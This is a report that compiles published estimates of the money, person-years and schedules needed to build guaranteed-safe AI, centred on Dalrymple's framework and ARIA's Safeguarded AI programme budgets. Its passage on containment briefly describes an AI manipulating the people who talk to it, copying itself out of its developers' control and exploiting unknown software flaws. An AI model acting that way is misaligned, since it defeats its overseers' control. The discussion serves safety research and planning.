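# Published estimates of the cost, staffing and time needed to build guaranteed-safe AI

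## What has to be built, and how its cost can be measured

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs in which developers deploy an AI system only with a quantitative safety guarantee, meaning a mathematical bound on the harm the system could do, backed by evidence that outsiders can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the family by three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, often a bound on the probability of harm. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Most AI safety work relies instead on testing, in which people search for bad behaviour and correct what they find, but a finite number of tests cannot rule out a failure that nobody thought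 to look for.

Guarantees of this kind are expensive. Dalrymple and colleagues write that guaranteeing even simple properties of ordinary software currently requires "highly specialised cognitive labour", though they expect AI to take over much of it. Proponents, funders and critics have published estimates of the money, people and years involved, but these often cover different things, so comparing them requires some idea of what has to be built.

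### A controller for part of an electricity grid

A company might want an AI system to decide, second by second, when the batteries in one district charge and discharge. This is a form of real-time power dispatch, one of the applications that Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed for the £59 million programme he then directed at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He wanted problems where the science is settled, where small differences in starting conditions do not overwhelm the outcome, and where the difficulty comes mostly from the number of components. Grids fit that description fairly well. There is also demand for safe controllers. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, which works on small devices at the edge of the grid, system operators have held back from learned controllers because these lack safety guarantees.

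The world model for this controller would contain equations for the district's lines, transformers and batteries, together with the range of demand, weather and equipment failure that the controller might meet. The model has to be sound, meaning that every statement in it is true, but it can be vague. For example, it could state only that evening demand will lie between 40 and 60 megawatts (invented figures), which is good enough if demand never leaves that range. The modeller can treat household behaviour the same way, by listing a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. Widening these ranges makes it easier to build a sound model, but it also makes the proof harder to find.

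*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives two examples of requirements that engineers would translate into mathematics for the specification: that voltage never drops below a set level, and that the grid always holds a set number of minutes of backup power. Dalrymple's 2024 document also includes a subtler form of specification, which limits the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

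The verifier then needs a proof. In Dalrymple's scheme, an AI system searches for one and outputs a proof certificate that a small trusted program can check. Operators deploy the controller only after the check succeeds. The search may be enormous, but Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that the checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. If the controller is a neural network, a closed-form proof may be infeasible. For such cases, Ammann proposes neural certificates in the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*. These are learned functions related to the Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as a system settles and whose existence therefore implies stability. A neural certificate is hard to train but much easier to check.

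Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the world model, and at level 4, somebody has proved that it follows soundly from physical law. In their ranking, only verifiers at level 8 or above count as giving strong guarantees. Level 8 requires a known limit on how much remains unchecked after a finite run, and level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. A cost estimate for "a verified grid controller" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the levels it covers.

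### What the guarantee would state, and what it would leave out

A guarantee for the district might be that, for every starting condition in a stated range and every pattern of demand, weather and failure that the model allows, the probability that voltage falls below V at any point in the next hour is at most δ. This guarantee holds only relative to the model, so it doesn't cover a coordinated attack that disables several substations if the model includes no such event. It also doesn't cover harms that the specification omits, or show that the machine in the control room is the one that the proof describes.

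Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and a proof shows that the controller meets the specification in the model over n steps, then one should believe that the controller meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. As an illustration (not theirs), with one decision per second and ε at one in a million, the bound is about 92% after a day and 55% after a week. To keep it at 99.9% for a day, ε would have to be about one in 86 million. The true probability of staying safe may be much higher, since many modelling errors would not affect the voltage. But the bound already assumes a perfect proof, so only a better model or a shorter horizon can raise it.

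Andrew Dickson argues this point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification covered bugs in the program but did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. He cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so flawless software would still leave about 80% of the risk. He concludes that nobody will get strong guarantees about physical behaviour in the near term, only guarantees about rough approximations of it over short periods.

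*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, concedes that the guarantees apply to a model rather than the real system. It argues that a deliberately conservative model can still support useful claims, and that a runtime monitor can compare the live system with the model and hand control to a cautious backup when the two diverge. This argument is stronger for a power grid than for Dickson's hardest cases, such as predicting what a new virus does to a human body, because grid physics is well understood and operators already monitor thousands of data points. Even for a grid, the estimate has to include the work of building the conservative model, the monitor and the backup.

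### One-off and per-application costs

The spending divides into work that many projects can share and work that each deployed system needs for itself. With N deployed systems, the total is

F + N(m + s + c + p + u)

where the letters in the bracket are average costs per application:

- F is the one-off cost of theory, tools and libraries. Ammann's list includes a common mathematical language for very different kinds of system, a version-controlled store for models and proofs, fast proof checkers, and interfaces through which people can review what AI agents write.
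- m is the cost of the world model, including the measurements that feed it.
- s is the cost of the safety specification, including the work of finding out what operators and the public will accept.
- c is the cost of a controller that can be verified. In practice this may be a package: Ammann describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour carries the certificate.
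- p is the cost of finding and checking the proof.
- u is the cost of upkeep over a stated service life. New rooftop solar panels change the grid, so engineers must revise the model, and a proof about the old model may no longer apply.

Human audit has no letter of its own, and its cost is counted under whatever the auditors examine, which will mostly be the model and the specification. Dalrymple requires teams of people to audit the models because the whole certification rests on them, so the modelling language must be readable. A machine can check the certificate but not whether 40 to 60 megawatts was the right range.

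Reducing one term can increase another. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which the verifier has to show only that the advanced controller will stay, over the next couple of steps, in states from which the backup controller could recover, rather than that it is always safe. This makes p smaller but c larger, since the company now pays for two controllers. Spending on F is meant to reduce every term in the bracket. Suppose, with invented numbers, that F is £50 million and the bracket comes to £4 million. One application then costs £54 million, while 25 cost £6 million each. Spending another £10 million on tools that cut the bracket to £3 million would break even at the tenth application.

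A cost estimate also depends on what counts as an application. Proponents argue that costs spread over time because different AI systems can reuse the same model and specification. This is true of a replacement controller in the same district, which needs a new c and p but little new m or s. A controller for the next district can use components from a library, but it still needs its own data on lines, batteries and demand.

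For verified software, m is almost zero. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from teams that would apply the programme's tools, notes that the world model in such software is implicit in the specification. Records from software projects can therefore inform estimates of s, p and u for a grid controller, but they are almost no help in estimating m. This gap matters if Dickson is right that measuring initial conditions can be the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system. Conservative models reduce the amount of measurement needed, but how much they reduce it for a real grid is an empirical question.

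### Units

Four units recur in the literature on verification, and none of them converts directly into another.

A person-year is one person working full time for one year. It measures labour and leaves out computing, equipment and management unless the source adds them. Money per line of code is spending divided by the size of the program. It makes projects look comparable even when one team proved full functional correctness (that the program does exactly what its specification says) and another proved only that the program never crashes. Lines of proof measure the length of the text that a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs, has accepted. Two teams can prove the same theorem at very different lengths, and an AI system can produce thousands of lines for very little money. Elapsed months measure calendar time, regardless of headcount. Three person-years could mean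 four people working for nine months or one person working for three years.

An example from Ammann shows how loosely a program's length predicts its cost. She cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If that means one engineer at an assumed £3,000 a week, the human cost would be between £6,000 and £51,000, or roughly £0.38 to £3.19 per line, a more than eightfold range for the same number of lines. These figures cover writing the software but not proving anything about it, so they can't be used as an estimate for verified code.

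Anyone making a conversion therefore needs to state the salary used, whether it includes overheads, and the scope of the work. The scope covers which of m, s, c, p and u the work included, whether the team built its own tools, and whether the total includes failed attempts.

### Four kinds of figure and three end points

Dalrymple forecast that ARIA's research could open new routes to safety and governance in 3 to 10 years, but gave no cost. A budget is what a funder has decided to spend, which can be well below what a task needs, or above it. ARIA set aside £5.4 million for about ten teams to run pilots of 12 to 15 months, an average of £540,000 per team (own arithmetic). Those teams were to study users' needs and draft models and specifications by hand, so the sum doesn't show what a certified controller would cost.

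Dalrymple argued that rival AI developers could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if the resulting defences against rogue AI could arrive in under 15 years and the restricted systems would meanwhile yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. The 15-year figure is a condition of this argument, but it is easily misread as a prediction of how long the work will take.

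A measured cost records what a finished project used. The well-known examples come from software, such as seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel. Measured costs are the most reliable numbers available, but each reflects the scope of the project it came from.

Even two figures of the same kind may refer to different achievements. The least demanding is a demonstration, such as the one the 2024 plan called for, in which a learned controller tested in simulation would have verifiable bounds and perform better than uncertified alternatives. In the grid example, this means N = 1, a simplified m and hardly any u.

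Production deployment in one domain is harder. The grid company must connect the controller to real equipment, keep the model up to date and renew the proof for as long as the system runs. ARIA called operational use by 2028 a "stretch goal". Ammann describes a scale that runs from toy examples and isolated lemmas to maintained systems that survive real-world change and adversarial pressure.

The most ambitious goal is a system that can contain very capable AI in general. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes containing AI that might manipulate the people who talk to it, copy itself out of its developers' control or improve itself. The AI's useful output would reach the world only through verified channels. The essay calls the approach less suited to problems that depend on the choices of particular individuals, which a model cannot reliably average out. It also calls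 the approach unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that a formal specification of safety seems out of reach. It proposes to reach generality through a workflow that produces a great many narrow applications, each with its own model and specification. N in the formula would then be very large, and even an accurate price for one grid controller would cover only one of those applications.

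## Forecasts by the framework's proponents

Dalrymple proposed an earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture, in December 2022. It sought generality through one enormous world model covering most of the ways in which an AI system could affect people, rather than through many narrow applications with a small world model each. The fullest set of figures for the plan comes from *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 post by Kolly and Segerie on the forum LessWrong ("davidad" is Dalrymple's nickname). Dalrymple proofread the post and wrote much of its annex. The main text is Kolly and Segerie's own account and includes their criticisms, so some of its figures are his and some are theirs.

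### A world model cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider

In the plan, AI models write the world model and people check it. Developers then train an agent inside the world model by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding it for good results. Model-checking software tries to prove bounds on how well the agent meets a list of requirements. An agent that passes operates in the real world for a limited time, perhaps a week, and directs narrower agents that each run for perhaps a minute. Its job would be some large intervention that protects humanity from dangerous AI, so the world model would have to be very large and describe the world at every scale from quantum chemistry upwards. Kolly and Segerie liken the world model to a cross between Google Earth and two video games, Grand Theft Auto and Kerbal Space Program.

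Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple accepts that this would be one of humanity's most significant science projects, but believes it would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. They give no figure or calculation. The comparison seems to cover only the world model (m in the cost formula above) for a single giant application, and not the specification, proof or upkeep.

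Dalrymple's comparison with the Large Hadron Collider gives a very high upper bound and no lower bound. Giudice (2011), in *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider*, calls the collider probably "the most complex and ambitious scientific project ever accomplished by humanity", so almost any other research project would also fall below that bound. The bound also depends on whether it covers construction alone or operation as well, and Dalrymple's remark could mean either. Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016), in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, include many years of operation, since their cost-benefit analysis runs to 2025 and beyond.

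If the collider cost 5 billion Swiss francs and a researcher costs 150,000 francs a year including overheads, the ceiling on labour is about 33,000 person-years, or 3,300 people working for ten years (own arithmetic). Both inputs are round assumptions, not figures from CERN's accounts. Each additional billion francs in the collider's assumed price raises the ceiling by about 6,700 person-years, while a cost of 250,000 francs per researcher lowers it to 20,000. Any spending on computing would reduce these numbers further. Computing could be a large expense because the agent has to train inside the simulation, and the plan simply assumes that running the simulation will not be excessively demanding.

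### The reading and the checking

In the post, Kolly and Segerie also write that the plan would involve reviewing 2 million scientific papers to extract the science for the world model, though only a handful would contain crucial information. They offer this number as a reason for optimism, arguing that people have already built Microsoft Flight Simulator and The Sims, that AI models will at some point be able to write such games quickly, and that working through the papers is only a bit harder. They do not say how long each paper would take or how much of the reading people would do.

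If people did all of it at one hour per paper, the job would take 2 million hours, or about 1,100 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year (own arithmetic). With the salary assumed above, it would cost about 170 million francs, or 3% of the assumed price of the collider. The total depends heavily on the time spent per paper. It would be 185 person-years at ten minutes per paper and 8,900 at eight hours, which is more than a quarter of the ceiling. A sensible team would skim first, and spending five minutes on every paper plus 40 hours on each of the best 1% would take about 540 person-years.

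Reading papers is probably the smaller part of the human work. In the plan, people verify the finished world model line by line, and nobody has published an estimate of how many lines it would have. Each line would also need more than one reader. In a later interview, the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Dalrymple imagines large teams who sign off small pieces of a model, much as companies like Google have three people approve each piece of code. If every paper led to 50 lines of model and a reviewer could check 100 lines an hour (both figures are invented), having three reviewers check each line would take about 1,700 person-years in total.

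These figures depend on there being enough qualified reviewers. The world model would use infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty in which an agent considers a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst one. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop the theory, claims that only three people fully understand the series of posts that sets it out. Kolly and Segerie call this a significant obstacle to a large international project. They see some hope in software such as AlgebraicJulia, which is meant to make similarly abstract mathematics usable by non-mathematicians. If such software proved inadequate, the project would have to train its reviewers first, and none of the figures above include training.

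### Objections to the collider comparison

A LessWrong reviewer commenting on Kolly and Segerie's post found it very implausible that making a good enough simulation is as easy as building the collider. The reviewer worried mainly about the computing power the simulation would need, and then about the difficulty of proving anything useful about an agent inside it. The reviewer suggested a robot factory run by AI as a test case. A plan of this kind would have to prove the factory safe before running it, and the reviewer doubted that it could, even though running factories seems like a minimum for AI worth having.

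The reviewer also endorsed another reader's objection about computers. In the reader's example, the only requirement is that a screen always shows which program is running on a machine. An AI system could violate this by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that nobody has discovered yet. To rule that out, the world model would seemingly have to either include every such flaw or describe a computer whose hardware and software are formally verified. The reader argued that if verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones, that expense alone could exceed the collider-sized budget.

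One reply was that the model does not need to represent the flaws. It can conservatively treat any action it cannot show to be safe as a possible exploit, and training can penalise the agent for such actions, so the agent learns to prefer simple behaviour that is easy to verify. The reader who had raised the objection agreed that bounding the risk of a single action is easier than showing that a whole system has no flaws, but still did not expect this approach to produce anything competitive soon. Another participant pointed out that the world model is meant to be a coarse projection of the world, which should require far fewer resources than a simulation.

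That last point greatly affects the cost. A reader with years of experience in quantum chemistry reported that simulating how atomic nuclei behave in a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. Kolly and Segerie agree that nobody could simulate even one room from the molecules up, but they reply that the model would go into chemical detail only where someone is doing chemistry. This works for cautious plans that stay within well-understood science, but not for plans that depend on new materials or chemistry, which are among the main reasons for wanting a very capable AI.

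None of these replies includes a cost estimate for the model, and Dalrymple's later account of his approach adds to the cost. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he describes the outermost layer of the scheme as a formally verified operating system on formally verified hardware, with proofs that extend down to the physics of semiconductors. By then he had also stopped relying on one giant model. In his first thesis for ARIA, he asks only for a model of the parts of the world relevant to the task, so the collider comparison was never tested and no longer applies to the work that ARIA funds.

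### What AI would have to automate

All these figures assume that AI does most of the work. Kolly and Segerie write that language models close to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would write the world model, with people giving high-level guidance and checking the result. Other language models would help people express their requirements formally, and would look for situations that meet the requirements but would still leave people unhappy. Model-checking would be mostly automatic.

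They support the last assumption by citing progress in verifying neural networks. The best methods handled about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. But methods for checking agents trained by reinforcement learning still worked only in simple environments, and the authors were unsure whether these could scale up within a few years.

They also acknowledged that the plan was impossible with the AI of 2023. They thought it needed models more capable than those that could publish papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and they expected models of that level to be able to improve themselves. The builders would therefore have to start when AI was already close to dangerous. Because training an AI system in this way is slow and expensive, the major laboratories would have to agree to stop building ever larger models for at least a year, and for longer if the simulation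 needed a lot of computing. This is the post's own criticism, not a claim of Dalrymple's. If people had to read the 2 million papers within that year, at an hour each, it would take about 1,100 full-time readers.

Dalrymple was more optimistic about how much could be done with weaker models. The LessWrong reviewer recalled disagreeing with him on whether AI systems created before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory at more than a tenth of normal productivity for a year without human help. The reviewer was very sceptical, but the two did not formally bet on it.

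In ARIA's first thesis, Dalrymple proposed a different division of labour, in which AI "copilots" at or near human level would write models and specifications under expert supervision. The systems that search for proofs could be far more capable than people, because a simple program would check their proofs. This division lowers the level of AI needed for modelling, but whether AI can write good enough models soon enough is still disputed.

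### The roadmap to 2029

The post's annex contains a four-stage roadmap. Kolly and Segerie introduce it as the ambitious version, in which everything happens as fast as possible.

| Stage | Date in the roadmap | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Academic proofs of concept | Third quarter of 2023 | Missed, and partly still open |
| 2. First projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 | No known project of this kind by that date |
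| 3. Joint commitment by laboratories to invest more in the plan | Late 2024 or 2025, and 2028 at the latest | First window missed, final date still ahead |
| 4. International consortium to build the system | 2029 | Not yet due |

Stage 1 consisted of a few intern projects. One was to work out a "meta-ontology", a common mathematical language for combining models from very different sciences. Others were to train language models to write formal models and guide a model checker, and to build a toy version of the video game Super Mario with infra-Bayesian uncertainty before applying the same method to electricity grids.

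The common language has required much more work than an internship. In December 2023, after the deadline had passed, Dalrymple still listed it as an open question for the first workshop of his ARIA programme. Some time later he said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that about 57 mathematicians were working on the theory. In May 2026, Ammann still described finding such a language as the aim of this work. The roadmap, which was explicitly a best case, was therefore wrong by more than two and a half years on the first item that anyone can check.

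One of the post's two authors reassessed the plan for LessWrong's review of posts from 2023, which ended in February 2025, and judged it on track in its non-technical parts and behind in its technical ones. The author was most concerned that nobody had built a prototype, not even the Super Mario toy, and thought the plan would probably not be finished in time. Dalrymple had won public funding through ARIA, which the author took to mean that he had gone straight to stage 3. That seems generous, because the roadmap defines stage 3 as an agreement among AI laboratories, not a government agency's grant programme. Dalrymple did obtain one thing that the roadmap lists under stage 3, a public position paper with well-known authors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark among its authors.

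The dates for the later stages are deadlines more than forecasts. The reason given for 2029 is that the consortium has to exist by then so that people who want fast progress in AI do not experience the plan as a slowdown. In stage 4 an international body only starts to build the system, and the roadmap has no date for finishing it. One reader in the discussion guessed that the simulation alone would take closer to 60 years than 6. Another, who had spent more than 20 hours discussing the plan with Dalrymple, gave the plan a 10 to 20% chance of becoming a credible alternative to ever larger language models within a couple of years.

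### The 15-year and 5% conditions

ARIA's first thesis gives two conditions for rival AI developers to hold back: the wait must be under 15 years, and restricted systems must meanwhile yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. Dalrymple argues that when both conditions hold, cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer can gain by changing strategy alone.

His Appendix B derives this from a game with two players. Each chooses either a safe design or the mainstream one. An accident is worth 0 to everyone, and winning the race with a mainstream system that happens to be aligned is worth 1. A player who chooses the safe design gives up some income for T years, during which it earns only a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would earn. After that it earns the full amount. The share of total value that it keeps is

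α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

where γ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of income next year. Dalrymple sets it at 1/1.0533, from a US interest rate of 5.33%. For his main example he takes T = 10 years and α₀ = 16.9%, so γᵀ is about 0.59 and α about 0.66.

He then needs four more numbers. The chance of an accident is 0.6% with the safe design and 50% with the mainstream one. A safe player racing against a mainstream player wins 5% of the time. The loser of a race won by an aligned mainstream system keeps 10% of the value, whereas a safe winner shares almost equally. The expected payoffs to a player are then:

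| | Other player safe | Other player mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Player safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players race, each player's entry is 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.28, because there is an accident half the time and otherwise each has an equal chance of getting 1 or 0.1. A player who races against a safe opponent wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which contributes 0.475. The remaining 0.03 comes from the cases where the safe opponent wins and shares.

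Each player does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If the other is safe, being safe yields 0.66 and racing yields 0.51. If the other races, being safe yields 0.08 and racing yields 0.28. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is stable for both players to be safe or for both to race, but both are better off if they are safe. A player should choose the safe design only if it believes there is at least a 57% chance that the other will too (own arithmetic). So even when the conditions hold, developers need some way to verify what their rivals are doing.

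The same formulas explain the thresholds of 15 years and 5%, which are round numbers near the edge of the region where cooperation is stable. Cooperation is stable as long as α is at least about 0.505 (this figure and those in the next two paragraphs are this report's own arithmetic). At exactly 15 years and 5%, α is about 0.486, which is slightly too low. With a yield of 5%, the players could wait at most 14.2 years, and to make 15 years stable the yield would have to be 8.6%.

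The 5% yield adds only about one year to the limit, since cooperation would still be stable for up to 13.1 years if the restricted systems produced nothing. The result depends mostly on the discount rate and the risk of an accident. At a discount rate of 1%, the limit with a 5% yield rises from 14 years to about 74. If the players think that mainstream AI has a 10% chance of causing an accident, rather than 50%, the limit falls to less than two years. Dalrymple describes 50% as the "minimally confident" value for somebody who does not know the risk, and he did not base it on evidence.

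The duration and the yield, the two axes of Dalrymple's chart, are inputs to this calculation, and the game only determines which combinations would make cooperation rational. Dalrymple marks three points on the chart, which he explains in a text description. He places the current perception of the field at 30 years of research and a 3% yield, where even mutual cooperation is worth less than a race. After a successful programme, the perception would be 13 years and 6%, and the reality 10 years and roughly the 17% used in the example. This last point is the closest thing in the document to a forecast of how long the work would take, but it is conditional on the programme's success, and the appendix uses it as a starting point without deriving it.

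On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Dalrymple gave a looser limit of about 12 years, or much longer if people came to discount the future less. ARIA has since stopped relying on the argument. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on such a workflow has become less likely and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Stage 4 of the older roadmap, the international consortium, depends on much the same consensus.

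### Other forecasts

In the same interview, Dalrymple estimated how long such a scheme would be useful. He distinguished a middle period, in which AI is too dangerous to release but people can still contain it, from a later one in which containment is hopeless. He assumed that effective computing power would grow tenfold every year and that the middle period would cover six or seven tenfold increases. This gives a median of six or seven years if nobody slowed down, although he said that radical uncertainty was appropriate. The 10-year scenario in the thesis is longer than the middle period, so the work would have to begin well before that period does, or the developers would have to hold back as the game requires. Dalrymple expected the first demonstration around 2028, close to the end of his programme.

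Another plan for the Open Agency Architecture came from the AI Objectives Institute. Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple and Segerie, divide a first prototype into nine projects. These range from software that turns a plain-language description of a decision into a mathematical one, to a method for bargaining between people with different preferences. The simplest version would rely on a council of experts who write down what they think each policy would lead to, rather than on a model of the whole world. The project descriptions contain no budgets, staff numbers or dates.

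Turan and colleagues give some indication of the size of the early work. They mention that Dalrymple and three others spent a few days on experiments in dividing a continuous range of states into a finite number of pieces, a step that many model checkers need. The results were promising for systems with few variables. Turan and colleagues also expect the architecture to slow AI development. They consider this good if all the major laboratories commit to the architecture, but warn that otherwise some may find the cost too high and choose a riskier path.

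*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the most widely supported statement of the framework, gives no total cost, headcount or completion date. It also does not estimate what it would take to move up a level in any of its three rankings.

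## Budgets, staffing and schedules of funded programmes

ARIA backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, or about £17 million a year (own arithmetic). An early outside expectation was £10 million to £50 million over three years, and the top of that range is also about £17 million a year.

The individual calls for proposals are more informative than this budget's total, because ARIA published a sum, a number of teams and usually a duration for each.

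### The original plan

Dalrymple divided the programme into three Technical Areas: Scaffolding (TA1), Machine Learning (TA2) and Applications (TA3). Scaffolding covered the tools that all the other teams would share. ARIA began with a £3.5 million call for the Theory part of Scaffolding, the mathematical languages in which later teams would write models, specifications and proofs (ARIA, 2024). ARIA lists 22 funded Theory projects, most of them led from universities. Together they are meant to produce a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation.

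In February 2025, ARIA's call for the Backend and the Human-Computer Interface offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams. The Backend teams had 27 months to build a version-controlled store for models and specifications, along with checkers for several kinds of proof. The Interface teams had 30 months to build the software people would use to write specifications, audit models and notice when live data stopped fitting a model. ARIA would review every project after 12 months and could stop it then.

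Sociotechnical Integration, the last part of Scaffolding, dealt with how people who disagree should settle what level of risk is acceptable. ARIA's call for this work offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. ARIA planned to later spend another £1 million studying the technology's effects on society.

Machine Learning, the largest item, was meant to adapt the most capable AI models available to four jobs: writing world models, reasoning consistently from them, verifying that a plan is safe, and training controllers that can switch to a backup when verification fails. In April 2025, ARIA's first-phase call offered £1 million in total to up to five teams, each with roughly one or two full-time people, who would spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. The second-phase call, in June, offered a single £18 million grant to an organisation that would do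 all the work in 2026 and 2027.

ARIA thought that the results could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so it attached unusual conditions to this grant. The winner had to be a UK non-profit organisation with strong security and a board dedicated to the public interest. Companies and universities could help found the organisation but could not host the research themselves. Applicants had up to 10 pages for technical questions and up to 40 for questions about how they would run the organisation. Some of the money would therefore have paid for building the organisation. The £18 million would not have covered the whole agenda. ARIA described the grant as a way to "kickstart" the work and required the winner to find at least £3.6 million from other sources.

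For Applications, ARIA's August 2024 call offered £5.4 million for the pilots described earlier. ARIA planned for about ten teams and funded nine, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Two to four teams would build full products in a second phase. ARIA gave the budget for that phase as £8.4 million in one place and £8.2 million in another.

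The last column of the table converts each budget into labour at £150,000 per person-year (own arithmetic).

| Part of the programme | Budget | Teams and duration | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: Theory | £3.5m | 22 projects | 23 |
| Scaffolding: Backend and Human-Computer Interface | £14.2m | 3–6 teams, 27 and 30 months | 95 |
| Scaffolding: Sociotechnical Integration, phase 1 | £3.4m | 2–6 teams, up to 18 months | 23 |
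| Scaffolding: Sociotechnical Integration, phase 2 | £1m | Call expected around late 2026 | 7 |
| Machine Learning, phase 1 | £1m | Up to 5 teams, 3.5 months | 7 |
| Machine Learning, phase 2 | £18m | 1 organisation, 2 years | 120 |
| Applications, phase 1 | £5.4m | About 10 teams, 12–15 months | 36 |
| Applications, phase 2 | £8.2m or £8.4m | 2–4 teams, to the end of 2027 | 55 or 56 |

These budgets add up to about £55 million. The other £4 million may have been set aside for the programme's own staff and events, or as a reserve.

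Scaffolding and Machine Learning were one-off costs (F in the cost formula) and together came to £41.1 million, three-quarters of the money in the calls. The second phase of Applications comes closest to a planned price for a single application. Its £8.2 million, divided among two to four teams, comes to £2.1 million to £4.1 million each. The pilot adds about £600,000 per team if the nine teams shared its £5.4 million equally. ARIA was therefore prepared to spend roughly £2.7 million to £4.7 million on taking one application from first interviews to a deployable product (own arithmetic). This range excludes the shared tools, the AI systems that the Machine Learning grant would have paid for, and any upkeep after 2027.

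### What 390 person-years leaves out

At a full cost of £150,000 per person per year, £59 million would pay for about 390 person-years, or 112 people working full-time for three and a half years. It would pay for 590 person-years at £100,000 and 295 at £200,000. The estimate of 390 is about 1% of the 33,000 person-years that the comparison with the Large Hadron Collider would have allowed for a single world model.

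This conversion counts all the money as pay and ordinary overheads, with nothing for computing, data, equipment, legal work or running the programme. It also excludes labour that ARIA did not pay for, including any that the £3.6 million of outside money would have funded.

The £3.5 million is also a poor guide to headcount. If the 57 or so mathematicians working on the theory had shared it equally, each would have received about £61,000, enough for five months' work at the assumed rate. Many of them presumably worked part-time or had other funding.

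The assumed rate can be far from an actual budget. In the first phase of Machine Learning, £1 million would pay for 2.9 person-years, at about £340,000 each, if five teams each had two people working full-time for three and a half months. With one person per team, the cost per person-year would double. ARIA allowed these teams to claim legal and accountancy costs for setting up the new organisation, which may explain part of the difference from the assumed rate.

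### Targets and deadlines

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple aimed for a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. An AI system would have to perform better and more robustly than existing operations, in a domain where full deployment would have a net present value of billions of pounds. The value requirement applies to the domain, not the demonstration, so a controller tested on a modest simulated grid could meet it.

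He set a harder target for Applications, getting an organisation to maintain "an actual production deployment in practice". This was part of the case that developers could wait for guaranteed-safe AI under the 15-year and 5% conditions, since companies would need evidence that the restricted systems were worth using.

By August 2024, ARIA had softened the production target by making operational use a "stretch goal". In the schedule it gave Machine Learning applicants in 2025, Applications teams would by the end of 2027 deliver either real pilot deployments or deployable products, which still fall short of maintained deployments.

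The same schedule shows how closely the parts depended on one another:

- In May 2026, the Machine Learning organisation would approve the requirements for the Backend and the Interface.
- In July 2026, ARIA would narrow the applications down to two to four areas.
- In September 2026, the Theory teams would hand over a full specification of the common language.
- In August or September 2027, the Backend and Interface teams would finish their software and pass its maintenance to the Machine Learning organisation.
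- By the end of 2027, the Applications teams would deliver.

This left only three or four months between the completion of the tools and the deadline for the products built with them. Applications teams could have started with prototypes, as ARIA intended, but the software would still have been changing. The schedule had also begun to slip. In 2024, ARIA planned to decide on the second phase of Applications in early 2026, but the 2025 schedule put the choice of application areas in July.

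### The Machine Learning grant is cancelled

Applications for the £18 million closed on 1 October 2025. Eight weeks later, ARIA announced that it would not award the grant. Dalrymple explained the decision in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). He said every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, showed the same thing. He now expected many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop to arrive soon "by default", because AI companies would develop them anyway.

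Dalrymple had told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer then suggested stopping the process immediately, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple attributed the decision to the falling value of a dedicated team and did not discuss the quality of the applications. The 2024 thesis had already listed as an open question whether the programme would attract strong enough participants in the UK, and the first-phase call had warned that ARIA might fund nobody. Outsiders cannot tell how much the quality of the applications contributed to the decision.

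ARIA moved the £18 million to the shared tools. If the rest of the plan had stayed the same, this would have raised the tools' budget from about £22 million to £40 million. The tools had been for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, but Dalrymple now wanted them to also cover software, hardware, groups of interacting AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge.

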